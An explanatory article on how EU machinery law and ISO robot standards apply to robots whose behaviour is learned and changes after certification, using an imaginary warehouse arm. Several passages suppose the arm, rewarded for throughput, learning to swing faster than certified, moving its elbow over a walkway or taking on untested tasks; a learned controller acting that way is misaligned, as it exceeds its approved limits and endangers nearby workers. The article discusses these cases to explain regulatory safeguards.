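# Limits on what learning robots may do after certification

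## What is a learning robot, and what does its certificate cover?

A learning robot is one whose movements come at least partly from a model trained on data rather than from instructions an engineer wrote. Such robots are beginning to sort parts in factories and handle goods in warehouses. Like other machines, they need certification, which is any formal finding that a product meets safety rules, whether by the maker alone, an outside body or a regulator. The finding rests on evidence about the robot at one moment. A download or a few weeks of practice can later change how the robot moves, and the old evidence then no longer fully describes it.

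The preamble to the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), describes machines that work on defined tasks in structured places but "can learn to perform new actions in this context".

### How a robot gets its certificate

An imaginary warehouse arm lifts cardboard boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on pallets. Its maker starts by writing down what the arm is for and the limits on its use: boxes up to a stated weight, a top speed of 1 metre per second, an indoor floor, trained staff, and a marked zone around the base. This statement matters because the European Union requires a machine to be safe when people install and maintain it properly and use it as intended, or under conditions that the maker could reasonably foresee. The maker could reasonably foresee a worker leaning in to free a jammed box, but probably not a customer bolting the arm to the back of a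 truck.

The maker next identifies the hazards, such as the arm striking someone, pinning someone against a rack, or dropping a box on a foot. For each hazard, the maker judges how severe and how likely the harm would be, then reduces the risk by changing the design where possible, next by adding guards and protective devices, and only then through warnings and training. Under European law, protective devices must prevent moving parts from starting while an operator is within reach, keep people from touching parts in motion, and stop the machine or keep it still if a component of the device fails. An emergency stop counts only as a backup to these measures.

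The warehouse arm's main protective device is a laser scanner that stops the arm when a person steps into the marked zone. Engineers call this a safety function, meaning one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase it. The size of the zone depends on the arm's speed. A faster arm needs more room to stop, so the scanner has to detect a person further away.

The maker then assembles the technical documentation and carries out the conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets the essential safety requirements. If the arm passes, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the product and keeps the documentation for at least ten years. Makers can assess most machinery themselves. Certain listed higher-risk categories go through stricter procedures, which may involve a notified body, an independent organisation with legal authority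 to carry out assessments. Even then, the assessment remains the maker's duty, because the maker knows the design best.

The assessment results in a finding about one configuration: this arm with this gripper and software, moving these boxes at this speed on this sort of floor. According to the preamble, the risk assessment should also address software updates that the maker already foresees at the time of sale, and risks from any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour. It does not cover updates that nobody had thought of by then. An inspector couldn't identify such an update from the plate on the arm either, because the law requires markings for the model or type, the year of construction and any serial number, but not the software version.

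### What makes a learned controller different

A conventional robot arm repeats a list of positions and speeds that an engineer has stored, so a tester can measure its path once and expect later runs to match. A learned controller has no stored path and instead computes each movement using a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by fitting them to recorded demonstrations or to the results of practice. In operation, the network receives camera images, joint positions and sometimes a written instruction, and computes the next small movement many times a second. If the box it is handling is turned by twenty degrees, the arm follows a different path, which no engineer specified and the tester may never have seen.

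Many humanoid robots split the work between two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). An "embodied reasoning" model plans the task, and a vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns the plan into low-level commands for the joints.

A robot's behaviour depends on more than its weights. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate the learned models from what they call the harness, which consists of the prompts, stored memories and skills, error-recovery logic and controller code. Changing either can alter what the robot does, so someone who rewrites the prompt that sets the arm's task has changed the arm, even if its weights stay the same.

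European authorities may ask for a product's source code or programming logic when they need it to verify compliance, and the law defines source code as text that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". A programmed arm's source code contains the path it will follow, but a learned arm's code is mostly routine arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them. Inspectors therefore have to rely largely on tests for evidence about how the arm will move, and tests can cover only a sample of the situations it will meet.

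Controllers of this kind have started to do factory work. On 10 November 2026, Parada announced a new VLA from Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). DeepMind had tried it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, using Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots. Another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robots sorted loose metal brackets into containers with 96% success, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The robots had to pick the brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line would need them.

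That is a real task in a real plant, though still a proof of concept. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, notes that DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial ran, how many attempts it counted or how fast the line moved. The 96% also measures task completion, so it would count a bracket in the wrong slot and an arm swinging through a space where somebody stood as the same kind of failure.

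Other robots have gone past the trial stage. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs for governing autonomous robots, cites two examples. Agility Robotics' Digit works commercially in logistics, and Diligent Robotics' Moxi has completed more than 1.25 million hospital deliveries, by its maker's count. The delivery count doesn't show how much of Moxi's movement comes from learned models, but it does show how long such robots can stay in use after they are first approved.

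### Four ways behaviour changes after approval

Eide and Holt sort robots into four "learning modes", a convenient way to classify what can happen to the warehouse arm once it is at work.

| | What changes | Who decides | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, new conditions | The surroundings and the inputs; the weights stay as they were | Nobody, or a customer who rearranges the site | At once, often without anyone noticing |
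| Gated update | The weights or the harness | The maker, who tests and releases a new version | On installation |
| Fleet learning | A shared model, retrained on data from many robots | The maker, or an automatic process that the maker set up | After retraining, on every robot that receives the model |
| In-service learning | One robot's weights, memory or skills | Nobody at the time; the maker chose the learning method earlier | While the robot works |

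A frozen model is a learned model whose parameters do not change in use. This is the simplest case with respect to the software, but the model's behaviour can still change when its inputs do. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, from humanoid.guide, reports that Gemini Robotics 2, the predecessor of the model in the Mercedes-Benz trial, succeeded in picking things up 76.3% of the time from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. A maker who had tested only on shelves would have overestimated performance on the floor by about 30 percentage points. These are DeepMind's own figures, and they measure success, which is not a direct measure of danger. Still, Zhou and colleagues likewise describe robots' ability to generalise as uneven across new objects and conditions. For the warehouse arm, a new supplier's glossy tape or a low winter sun through the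 loading door might be enough to affect performance. Engineers call such a change in conditions drift when it weakens the evidence behind the certificate.

With a gated update, the maker trains a new version, tests it and then decides whether to release it. Releases can come quickly. Gemini Robotics 2 appeared on 30 July 2026 and version 2.5 on 10 November, less than fifteen weeks later. Across more than 200 tasks, DeepMind reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before and execution 20% to 30% faster. If the warehouse arm received an update like that, its maker would have to find out whether the arm was hesitating less between movements and never exceeding 1 m/s, or was swinging faster.

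In fleet learning, many robots send data back to the maker, which retrains a common model on the pooled data and sends it out to all of them. Each robot can then use what the others have learned. Google DeepMind (2025) observed something close to this with training data, when tasks that it had presented only to its ALOHA 2 robot also worked on the Apollo humanoid and a two-armed Franka robot, though the robots were not working for customers. Fleet learning could therefore change what a certified robot can do because of work that other robots did. Suppose another customer's arms spend the spring lifting sacks of pet food. By summer, the box-stacking arm may have a model that can lift sacks, even though it has never handled one. If the model picks up a bad habit from the pooled data, every arm gets that too. A maker can also test the new model and deliberately release it, which makes fleet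 learning a gated update.

In-service learning is different because there is no release. The arm tries a slightly quicker swing, moves more boxes per hour and keeps the change. Zhou and colleagues write the weights after *k* rounds of learning as Θ*ₖ* and the harness as *Hₖ*. The assessor examined the pair (Θ₀, *H*₀), but after one round the arm runs on (Θ₁, *H*₁), which a learning procedure produced from the arm's own experience. Each later pair starts from the one before. Eide and Holt consider a robot in this mode "genuinely different after one month of deployment".

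Zhou and colleagues report that in most systems today, people still make the final choice of which update to adopt. They found no robot in the literature that meets their full definition of recursive self-improvement, in which a robot also gets better at improving itself. But even without meeting that definition, a robot that retained one change to its speed would be operating outside what its certificate covers.

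Eide and Holt would limit a robot's independence according to how it learns. Their scale runs from A0, remote control, to A5, fully open autonomy. A robot with a frozen model or gated updates could reach A4, and one that learns on site could reach A3. Fleet learning would be limited to A2 unless each site has its own gate. Its cap is lower than that for a single robot learning unsupervised, presumably because a bad update would reach the whole fleet at once. The caps are proposals from one company, and no regulator has adopted them. Whether robots should learn at all after certification is a separate dispute.

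### Motion, task and surroundings

Suppose that a year after certification, the warehouse arm has learned to swing boxes at 1.5 m/s and to pick up objects other than boxes. Eide and Holt distinguish capability from permission. The arm can now do both things, but nobody has determined that it is allowed to. A learning robot can go beyond what its certificate covers in three ways.

The first is motion. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a 10 kg box that carried 5 joules at 1 m/s carries 11.25 joules at 1.5 m/s, and with the same braking force the arm needs 2.25 times the distance to stop. The maker sized the scanner's zone for the slower arm, so a person who steps into it now may be within reach before the arm stops, even though the scanner works as it did on the day of the assessment. Speed is the easiest part of motion to measure, but the route matters too. An arm that keeps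 to 1 m/s but has found a shorter route, with its elbow out over the walkway, is also moving in a way the certificate doesn't cover.

A robot's task can change while its motion stays within bounds. Say the arm starts lifting tins of paint at a permitted speed of 0.8 m/s. The maker's hazard analysis covered only cardboard boxes, which have flat tops and do little damage when they fall from a suction gripper. It didn't cover the hazards of a tin, which is harder and may be heavier for its size, has a rim that may break the suction seal, and can spill paint that makes the floor slippery for the people who clean it up.

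A change in a robot's surroundings can take it outside what its certificate covers, even if the robot has learned nothing. Suppose the warehouse manager needs space and moves a packing table two metres closer to the arm. People now stand at the edge of the scanner's zone all day, and temporary staff who never had the training walk through it to reach the loading door. The arm's weights and top speed haven't changed, so the maker has no reason to check the arm again unless the manager mentions the table.

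## What does European law demand of a machine that learns?

On 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive as the law that new machinery must meet throughout the European Union. The European Commission, the Union's executive, had found gaps in product safety law on artificial intelligence and robotics. Its February 2020 report on those gaps was one reason for the change and is cited in the new law's preamble.

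Most of the rules a learning robot must satisfy are in Annex III, which lists essential health and safety requirements. These specify the result and leave the method to the maker. If a maker follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard whose reference the Union has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. A maker who chooses not to follow one must still meet the requirements. Where the state of the art does not allow a maker to reach an objective, the maker must get as close to it as possible. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the minutes of a group in which national authorities meet industry, trade unions and standards bodies, records that manufacturers' associations have already cited this clause over a new rule on overhead power lines. A maker who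 cannot prove how a large neural network will behave in every situation may well cite it too.

### Foreseeing what the machine will learn

The maker of the warehouse arm has to list its hazards before selling it. For a machine whose behaviour can evolve, Annex III extends the list to hazards that may arise later in the machine's life, if they were foreseeable when it went on sale and come from an intended evolution of its "self-evolving behaviour or logic". The maker has to reduce these risks like any others.

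Suppose the arm learns from practice, and its maker rewards it for boxes moved per hour. The learning is meant to make the arm swing faster, so the assessment has to cover an arm moving at 1.5 m/s even though it leaves the factory moving at 1 m/s. The case is harder if the arm's elbow starts to drift out over the walkway. Nobody intended that, although an engineer might have guessed that the learning would produce shortcuts. The wording about intended evolution does not clearly cover the drift, but the ordinary duty to identify the hazards a machine may generate probably does.

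Only the preamble mentions foreseen software updates, and a preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties. The matching passage of Annex III covers only evolving behaviour. Makers have another reason to plan for updates early, because a change they foresaw or planned falls outside the Regulation's definition of a substantial modification, the kind that requires a new conformity assessment.

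The assessment must also cover interactions between machines that work together as a whole. If the arm learns to release boxes sooner, the maker of the combined line has to consider how that affects the next machine.

### Limits on the control system

The rules most relevant to learning are in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which deals with control systems. Some apply to every machine, while others apply only to machines that have self-evolving behaviour or logic and work with varying levels of autonomy.

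A self-evolving control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". If the maker of the warehouse arm defined its task as stacking boxes, the arm breaks this rule when it starts lifting tins of paint, even if it lifts them perfectly. The Regulation does not define "task and movement space", so the rule's effect depends on how the maker sets the limits of that space.

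European Union law allows a machine to learn, but prohibits changes to its settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or an operator makes them. This prohibition expressly includes the learning phase and applies to all control systems, self-evolving or not. The maker must also set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and learning may not change those limits if that could create a hazard. The arm may therefore learn to grip a box nearer its centre, but it may not learn to save time by shrinking the stopping zone around the scanner.

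The word "could" makes compliance difficult, because a robot that learns in service may make thousands of small changes to its weights. Its maker must either know before each change takes effect that it can't create a hazard, or make sure that another part of the machine keeps the result harmless whatever the robot learns. Checking each change in advance looks impractical for a robot that learns from minute to minute, which leaves makers with the second option.

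A neighbouring rule forbids the machine's parameters from changing in an uncontrolled way where that could lead to a hazardous situation. The Regulation does not define "parameter", which machine builders use for settings such as maximum speed and people who train neural networks use for weights. If it includes weights, the rule would apply directly to every round of in-service learning.

The Regulation also requires that a self-evolving machine can be corrected "at all times" to maintain its inherent safety. It doesn't specify who makes the correction or how. Since other sections already require a stop control and, with some exceptions, an emergency stop, correction presumably means more than switching the machine off. Restoring the last approved model or deleting a skill that has gone wrong would qualify. A maker who relies on restoring earlier models needs to keep them and a way to load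 them. A robot that can only receive them over a network would be hard to correct while the network is down.

Some of the older rules apply in new ways when a machine learns. For example, protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command. Once the warehouse arm has learned to move too fast for its scanner's zone, it would be difficult to call the scanner fully effective, even though nobody has changed the scanner.

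The Regulation also requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to respond appropriately to people and to tell its operators, in a way they can understand, "what it is going to do and why". The machine could show what it is going to do by projecting an outline on the floor. Explaining why is harder, because a learned controller has no list of reasons that an engineer could put on a screen. A humanoid with a separate planning model could display its plan in words, though the model that moves the joints might still do something slightly different.

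### What the machine must record

Annex III contains several record-keeping duties, in section 1.2.1 and in section 1.1.9, which concerns protection against corruption of software and data.

| Duty | Machines | Content | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing log (1.2.1) | All | Data about interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale or first use | Five years after the upload |
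| Safety decision data (1.2.1) | Self-evolving | Data on the safety-related decision-making of software-based safety systems | One year after collection |
| Software identification (1.1.9) | All | The installed software that the machine needs in order to operate safely | Available at all times |
| Evidence of changes (1.1.9) | All | Legitimate or illegitimate interventions in the software, and modifications of the software or its configuration | None stated |

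The plate on the arm doesn't show which safety-relevant software is running, but an inspector can find this out from the machine itself, and the information must be easily accessible. The maker must also identify which software and data are critical for compliance and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The mention of data is useful because it is debatable whether a file of model weights is software.

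The tracing log and the safety decision data exist only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The five-year log covers versions of safety software. If the warehouse arm has a conventional scanner and its learned controller only moves boxes, a new model for that controller may not count as safety software. In that case, only the general duty to collect evidence of modifications would apply to the update.

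The one-year record covers decisions by safety systems. After an accident, it could show when the scanner detected a person and when it ordered a stop, but not why the arm was swinging towards that person. If the authority asks for the data fourteen months later, the maker may already have lawfully deleted it.

These duties fit in-service learning badly, because the five years run from an upload and nobody uploads anything when the arm learns. The Regulation also doesn't settle whether a change that the arm makes to its own weights counts as a modification of the installed software. If it does, the arm must collect evidence of its own learning.

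### When an outside body must assess the machine

Annex I, the Regulation's list of machinery that needs a stricter assessment, does not include robot arms as a category, so their makers can normally assess them themselves. But Part A of the annex includes two categories that depend on machine learning. Item 5 covers separately sold safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" to perform safety functions. Item 6 covers machinery with an embedded system of this kind, where the system has not been placed on the market separately. A notified body must take part in the assessment of everything in Part A, as the European Commission confirmed at the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

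If the maker of the warehouse arm replaced the laser scanner with a camera and an in-house neural network that recognises people, the arm would come under item 6. If the maker bought the detector from a supplier instead, the supplier would have to take it to a notified body under item 5, and the maker would not need to take the arm to one merely because it contains the detector. A conventional detector sold separately is in Part B of the annex, so its supplier can self-certify if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

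The preamble explains this difference. Self-evolving systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and are connected to networks, and the European Union believes these traits might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) sets out how the notified bodies have agreed to handle the two items. A notified body can examine the design and a specimen of the product (type-examination), assess the maker's quality system (full quality assurance), or check an individual machine (unit verification). A type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years, which is a long time for a product whose maker may release a new model every few months. Certificates under the old directive stay valid until their expiry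 dates, but a machine that has to meet new AI requirements may need a supplementary certificate, which can cover those requirements alone.

According to Sheet 00.513 in the same collection, the notified body assesses only the embedded system under item 6, not the whole machine. The sheet is guidance rather than law, but the Commission's expert group endorsed it on 7 November 2025, and it follows the wording of item 6. In the example, the notified body would examine the network that detects people but not the model that moves the arm, however much that model learns.

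The assessment procedure rewards makers for keeping machine learning out of safety functions. Suppose two robot arms have the same learned controller, but one uses a laser scanner for safety and the other uses a learned detector developed in house. The first maker can assess the entire product alone, while the second has to pay a notified body, wait for its assessment, and return when the certificate expires.

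The advantage is only procedural, however, because the requirements of Annex III apply to both arms. It is also harder to get than it looks. If the hazard analysis relies on the learned controller to keep below 1 m/s or to slow down near people, the controller performs a safety function, whatever the maker calls it. To stay out of Part A, the maker has to add a separate conventional device that enforces the speed. This gives makers a reason to put learned controllers inside conventional safeguards, which isn't a bad outcome.

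The extra procedure could still harm workers if it deters makers from using a better detector. A scanner that measures distances in one flat plane may miss a hand reaching in above the beam, and it can't tell a person from a pallet. A camera with a good neural network might detect the hand and tell the person from the pallet. There is no way yet to know how often makers will be deterred. According to the European Commission, the machinery rapporteur of CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, observed in April 2025 that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. The Regulation did not apply at that point, so it can hardly have been the main cause.

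### What "self-evolving" means

All of this depends on the term "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that only a small share of machine learning models keep learning once they are in use, while the rest have fixed parameters. If the term refers only to learning after sale, items 5 and 6 do not cover a people detector with fixed parameters, but if it refers to any trained model, they cover nearly every learned safety function.

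The narrow reading gives "self-evolving" its ordinary meaning. A frozen model doesn't evolve, and if its maker replaces it with a new version, the maker has made the change. If every trained model counted, "self-evolving" would add nothing to the adjacent phrase, "using machine learning approaches". The preamble also excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the rules on third-party assessment. Makers of detectors with frozen models would benefit most from this reading.

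Intertek supports the broad reading, which it calls "capability-based". On this view, a system that learned only before sale still counts if its training gave it the ability to adapt its behaviour. *Self evolving behaviour in machinery*, published by Intertek, extends this to models with fixed parameters that respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek bases the view on its research and on expert interpretations, but it also sells AI assessment services and would benefit if more systems counted.

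There is nevertheless a good argument that the category covers frozen detectors. The preamble excludes software that is both incapable of learning and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A neural network is trained to recognise people, not programmed in that sense, so a frozen detector meets at most one of the two conditions. The reasons for having the category also support including it. A frozen network is as opaque as one that is still learning and depends just as much on its training data. If it fails to detect people in dark overalls against a dark floor, it is dangerous from the first day of use.

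Other organisations use language that fits the broad reading without arguing for it. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes Part A as covering machinery that uses AI as a safety function. IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, presents the passage on evolving behaviour in Annex III as the Regulation's definition of AI.

The Commission's wording is also loose. At a meeting in 2025, it described its request for new standards as covering "Artificial Intelligence (AI) powered safety features", which could include both frozen models and learning ones. It also said that its official guide would offer examples and best practice, and that binding interpretation was a matter for the Court of Justice. The experts drafting the guide disagree. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide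 variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it would leave a gap outside Annex I. The same term determines which machines must keep to a task and movement space, record their safety decisions for a year and remain correctable at all times. If frozen models don't count, none of these duties would apply to an arm whose maker sends it a new model every quarter. Yet the duties were written for robots whose behaviour changes, and such updates are the most common way that happens. The general rules would still apply, including the one that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

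A court could avoid this by reading the term more broadly in Annex III than in Annex I. The exclusion in the preamble concerns only third-party assessment, and the rules in Annex III refer to self-evolving behaviour "or logic" without mentioning machine learning. Using nearly the same term in two senses within one law would be strange, though not unheard of.

In 2027, the dispute may matter less to suppliers who sell people detectors separately, because they would probably need a notified body on either reading. The narrow reading puts a frozen detector in Part B, but Part B products also need a notified body when harmonised standards don't cover all the relevant requirements, and no harmonised standard under the Regulation yet deals with AI. The dispute matters more to a maker who builds a frozen detector into a machine, because under the narrow reading that maker could do the whole assessment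 alone.

### How machinery left the AI Act's main regime

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, reduced how much of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machinery. It moved machinery from Section A of the Act's annex of product laws, where products face the full requirements for high-risk systems, to Section B, where they face only a handful of the Act's provisions. Under the original rules, the Machinery Regulation would have applied to a machine with an AI safety component, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements would have applied to the component.

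In principle, a maker therefore no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. EUROGIP adds that the aim was to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes next.

The Commission now has to add AI requirements to Annex III through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that either the European Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The articles they must reflect do not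 include the one that contains the AI Act's rule on pre-determined changes.

Monitoring and incident reporting could matter a great deal for a robot that changes after sale, but they will fit poorly in Annex III, which covers how makers design and build machines. The Commission could copy them almost word for word or reduce them to design features, such as a robot's ability to send performance data to its maker.

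The new requirements will apply only to AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. A component counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment. The amendment also tightened the definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks, and AI that solely provides automation, convenience or better performance does not meet this test. The definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. The controller that stacks boxes looks like automation, but it could easily fall under this second part because it swings 10 kg boxes.

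This may not matter for the arm with the laser scanner, which doesn't meet the other condition because it needs no third-party assessment. Items 5 and 6 will matter more in 2028 than in 2027, because they will then decide who has to involve a notified body and, for most robots, who has to meet the additional AI requirements. The incentive to keep learning out of safety functions will grow, and the argument over "self-evolving" will matter more.

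The amendment did not postpone the Machinery Regulation's own rules, so items 5 and 6 and the existing text of Annex III still apply from 20 January 2027, up to eighteen months before the AI-specific additions. The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other products now start on the same date as those additions, in August 2028. In the meantime, makers can follow harmonised standards under the AI Act, and authorities will presume that a high-risk system that meets those standards also meets the corresponding parts of Annex III.

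The notified bodies will have to revise some of their guidance, because Sheet 00.514 takes its wording from an AI Act article that no longer applies to machinery. The sheet requires bodies that handle items 5 and 6 to meet certain competence conditions in the AI Act, without becoming full notified bodies under that law.

### The missing guide and standards

The Commission's guide to the Regulation will not be binding, but makers, inspectors and notified bodies are likely to treat it as the standard explanation. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) planned to have draft texts on AI by 12 January 2026. By April the leader of the AI sub-group had written a "base" proposal to get past disagreements, and the experts were still working through comments on it.

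IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that on 5 November the expert group endorsed four chapters, which cover protection against corruption, seating and restraints, vibrations, and overhead power lines. The corruption chapter also explains the five-year tracing log. In October the editorial group had still not fully approved the drafts on AI-supported safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. The whole guide was due for publication in the last quarter of 2026. The endorsed chapters don't cover the task and movement space, changes during learning, or the meaning of "self-evolving".

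Standards are further behind. The Commission adopted its standardisation request on 20 January 2025 and gave the most urgent items a one-year deadline. It wanted the work on AI safety features to build on general standards under the AI Act, which were also late. In April 2025 the CEN-CENELEC rapporteur knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. A year later, reviewers had almost finished checking around 670 existing machinery standards against the new law, and the Commission said it would attach restrictions to standards that failed to cover new requirements, including those on AI. Work on protection against corruption has got furthest, and IBF Solutions reports that a dedicated standard, EN 50742, has reached its final draft.

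Manufacturers asked for more time. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* describes a paper from four associations that represent makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and materials-handling equipment. The associations argued that items 5 and 6 were still unclear, which left engineers unsure how to design safety systems and software. They wanted both items postponed until at least 24 months after the guide clarified them. Even if the guide had been finished by the end of 2026, both would have waited until at least the end of 2028. The associations also asked to postpone the rules on corruption and the five-year log until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, takes full effect.

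The ETUC opposed both requests in November 2025. It pointed out that nobody knew when the guide would be ready, so a delay tied to it might have no end. It also warned that buyers couldn't tell compliant machines from those sold under looser transitional rules. These objections are strong, but its claim that Annex I is already clear is much weaker, because the experts drafting the guide could not agree on the subject five months later.

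Industry then dropped the request on AI. The *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), from CEMA, the association of agricultural machinery makers, concerns only corruption and the log. The associations gave no reason for the change, though IBF Solutions suggests they may have thought a narrower request was more likely to succeed. In April 2026 the Commission replied that it foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity rules.

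Notified bodies can work on items 5 and 6 despite the lack of standards. According to the ETUC, accreditation bodies can approve these bodies on the basis of state-of-the-art procedures, competent staff, demonstrations on test models and information from makers. A supplier who brings a learned people detector to a notified body in early 2027 will therefore get an assessment based largely on that body's own view of adequate testing, and another body might require different tests.

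## How are the permitted tasks and movements defined?

The Machinery Regulation requires a self-evolving machine to stay within a task and movement space that the maker has to define. Makers can draw on decades of work with industrial robots to set the movement limits, most of which are measurable quantities. Tasks are harder to bound, because the safety of an action depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby.

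### Where the robot may move

The main standard for industrial robots is the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 10218, which has two parts. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the robot by itself. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the objects the robot handles and the program it runs.

The standard distinguishes three spaces around a robot. The maximum space is everything that the robot's moving parts, gripper and load could reach. The restricted space is the part of the maximum space to which limiting devices confine the robot. The operating space is the part of the restricted space that the robot uses while it carries out its program.

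Suppose the warehouse arm can reach 2.5 metres with a box in its gripper, and a walkway runs 2 metres from its base, inside the maximum space. The maker limits the arm to 1.7 metres on that side, so the restricted space excludes the walkway. The operating space is smaller still, a curved band between the conveyor and the pallet.

Nobody can work out the operating space of an arm with a learned controller by reading a program. The maker could record ten thousand runs and draw an outline around them, but an oddly turned box on the next run might send the elbow outside it. The restricted space doesn't depend on what the controller commands, so it is the more useful boundary to write into a learning robot's technical documentation.

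The limiting device can be a steel block that the arm runs into, a switch at the end of a joint's travel, or software that checks the joint positions. ISO also provides for dynamic limits, which change while the robot works. For example, a dynamic limit could keep the arm out of the pallet area while somebody swaps the pallet. Part 1 also includes functions that limit speed, stopping time and stopping distance.

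Limits that rely on electronics or software have to be safety-rated, meaning the maker can show how rarely they fail dangerously. The earlier standards generally required performance level d, which corresponds to a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour. The new edition assigns a default level to each safety function, according to IBF Solutions, and the designer can adopt it or carry out a detailed risk assessment instead. A controller that learned to stay below 1 m/s through rewards in training has no such rating.

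### How far away people must be

An arm can work without a fence if it always stops before anyone can reach it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The minimum distance between the person and the arm is:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

For the warehouse arm, we assume that a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, that the scanner and controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and that the arm brakes at 4 m/s². The table gives the result in metres for three arm speeds.

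| Term | Meaning | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks while the arm reacts and brakes | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Sr | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Ss | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| C + Zd + Zr | C: how far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it; Zd: possible error in the person's measured position; Zr: possible error in the robot's | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
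| S | Minimum distance | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.86 |

At 1 m/s the arm needs 0.25 seconds to brake. With the 0.1-second reaction time, it takes 0.35 seconds to stop, and the person walks 0.56 metres in that time. The arm moves 0.1 metres before the brakes act and another 0.125 metres while braking (the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration).

The person's walking adds the most to the required distance at every arm speed, because the person keeps approaching until the arm has stopped. If the maker designed the layout for a distance of 0.99 metres and the arm then learns to swing at 1.5 m/s, the zone is 40 centimetres too short. At 2 m/s it is almost 90 centimetres too short. The maker would have to enlarge the zone, perhaps across the walkway, or limit the arm to its old speed.

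A speed limit alone isn't always enough, though. Suppose the arm starts lifting tins of paint heavy enough to halve its braking to 2 m/s². At the approved speed of 1 m/s, it now needs 1.51 metres. A limit on stopping distance would force the arm to slow down, provided the robot had data on the weight of its load.

The allowance of 0.2 metres for C and the two Z terms is also fairly low. Real layouts often need a much larger one because people can reach in over a scanner's beam.

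### When the robot may touch people

Some robots work so close to people that contact is expected. Their makers limit speed and force so that a bump doesn't injure anyone, a method called power and force limiting. According to the guard manufacturer Axelent, the 2025 standard uses a model of the body with separate limits for each region on force per square centimetre and on energy in joules. The limits for the head and neck are very low. The standard also distinguishes transient contact, in which the person can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps part of the body, such as a hand against a table.

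The pressure a robot arm puts on a person depends on the object it carries as much as on the arm itself. A 50-newton push through 10 square centimetres of padding exerts 5 newtons per square centimetre, while the same push through a blade edge of 0.05 square centimetres exerts 1,000. An arm that can safely nudge people while carrying a carton may therefore be unsafe to touch while carrying a screwdriver.

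In part 2, ISO (2025) explains that the standard doesn't use the term "collaborative robot" because a maker can validate only an application as collaborative, never a robot by itself. It compares two loads, a small hot metal bolt and a large box of paper tissues, to show that similar applications can carry different risks.

### Robots that travel

Part 2 of ISO 10218 excludes mobility hazards when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Standards for walking robots are still being developed. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a French trade article, reports that ISO had published none of five relevant texts when the article's author checked. Of these, ISO 25785-1 is the most likely to cover a humanoid walking through a factory.

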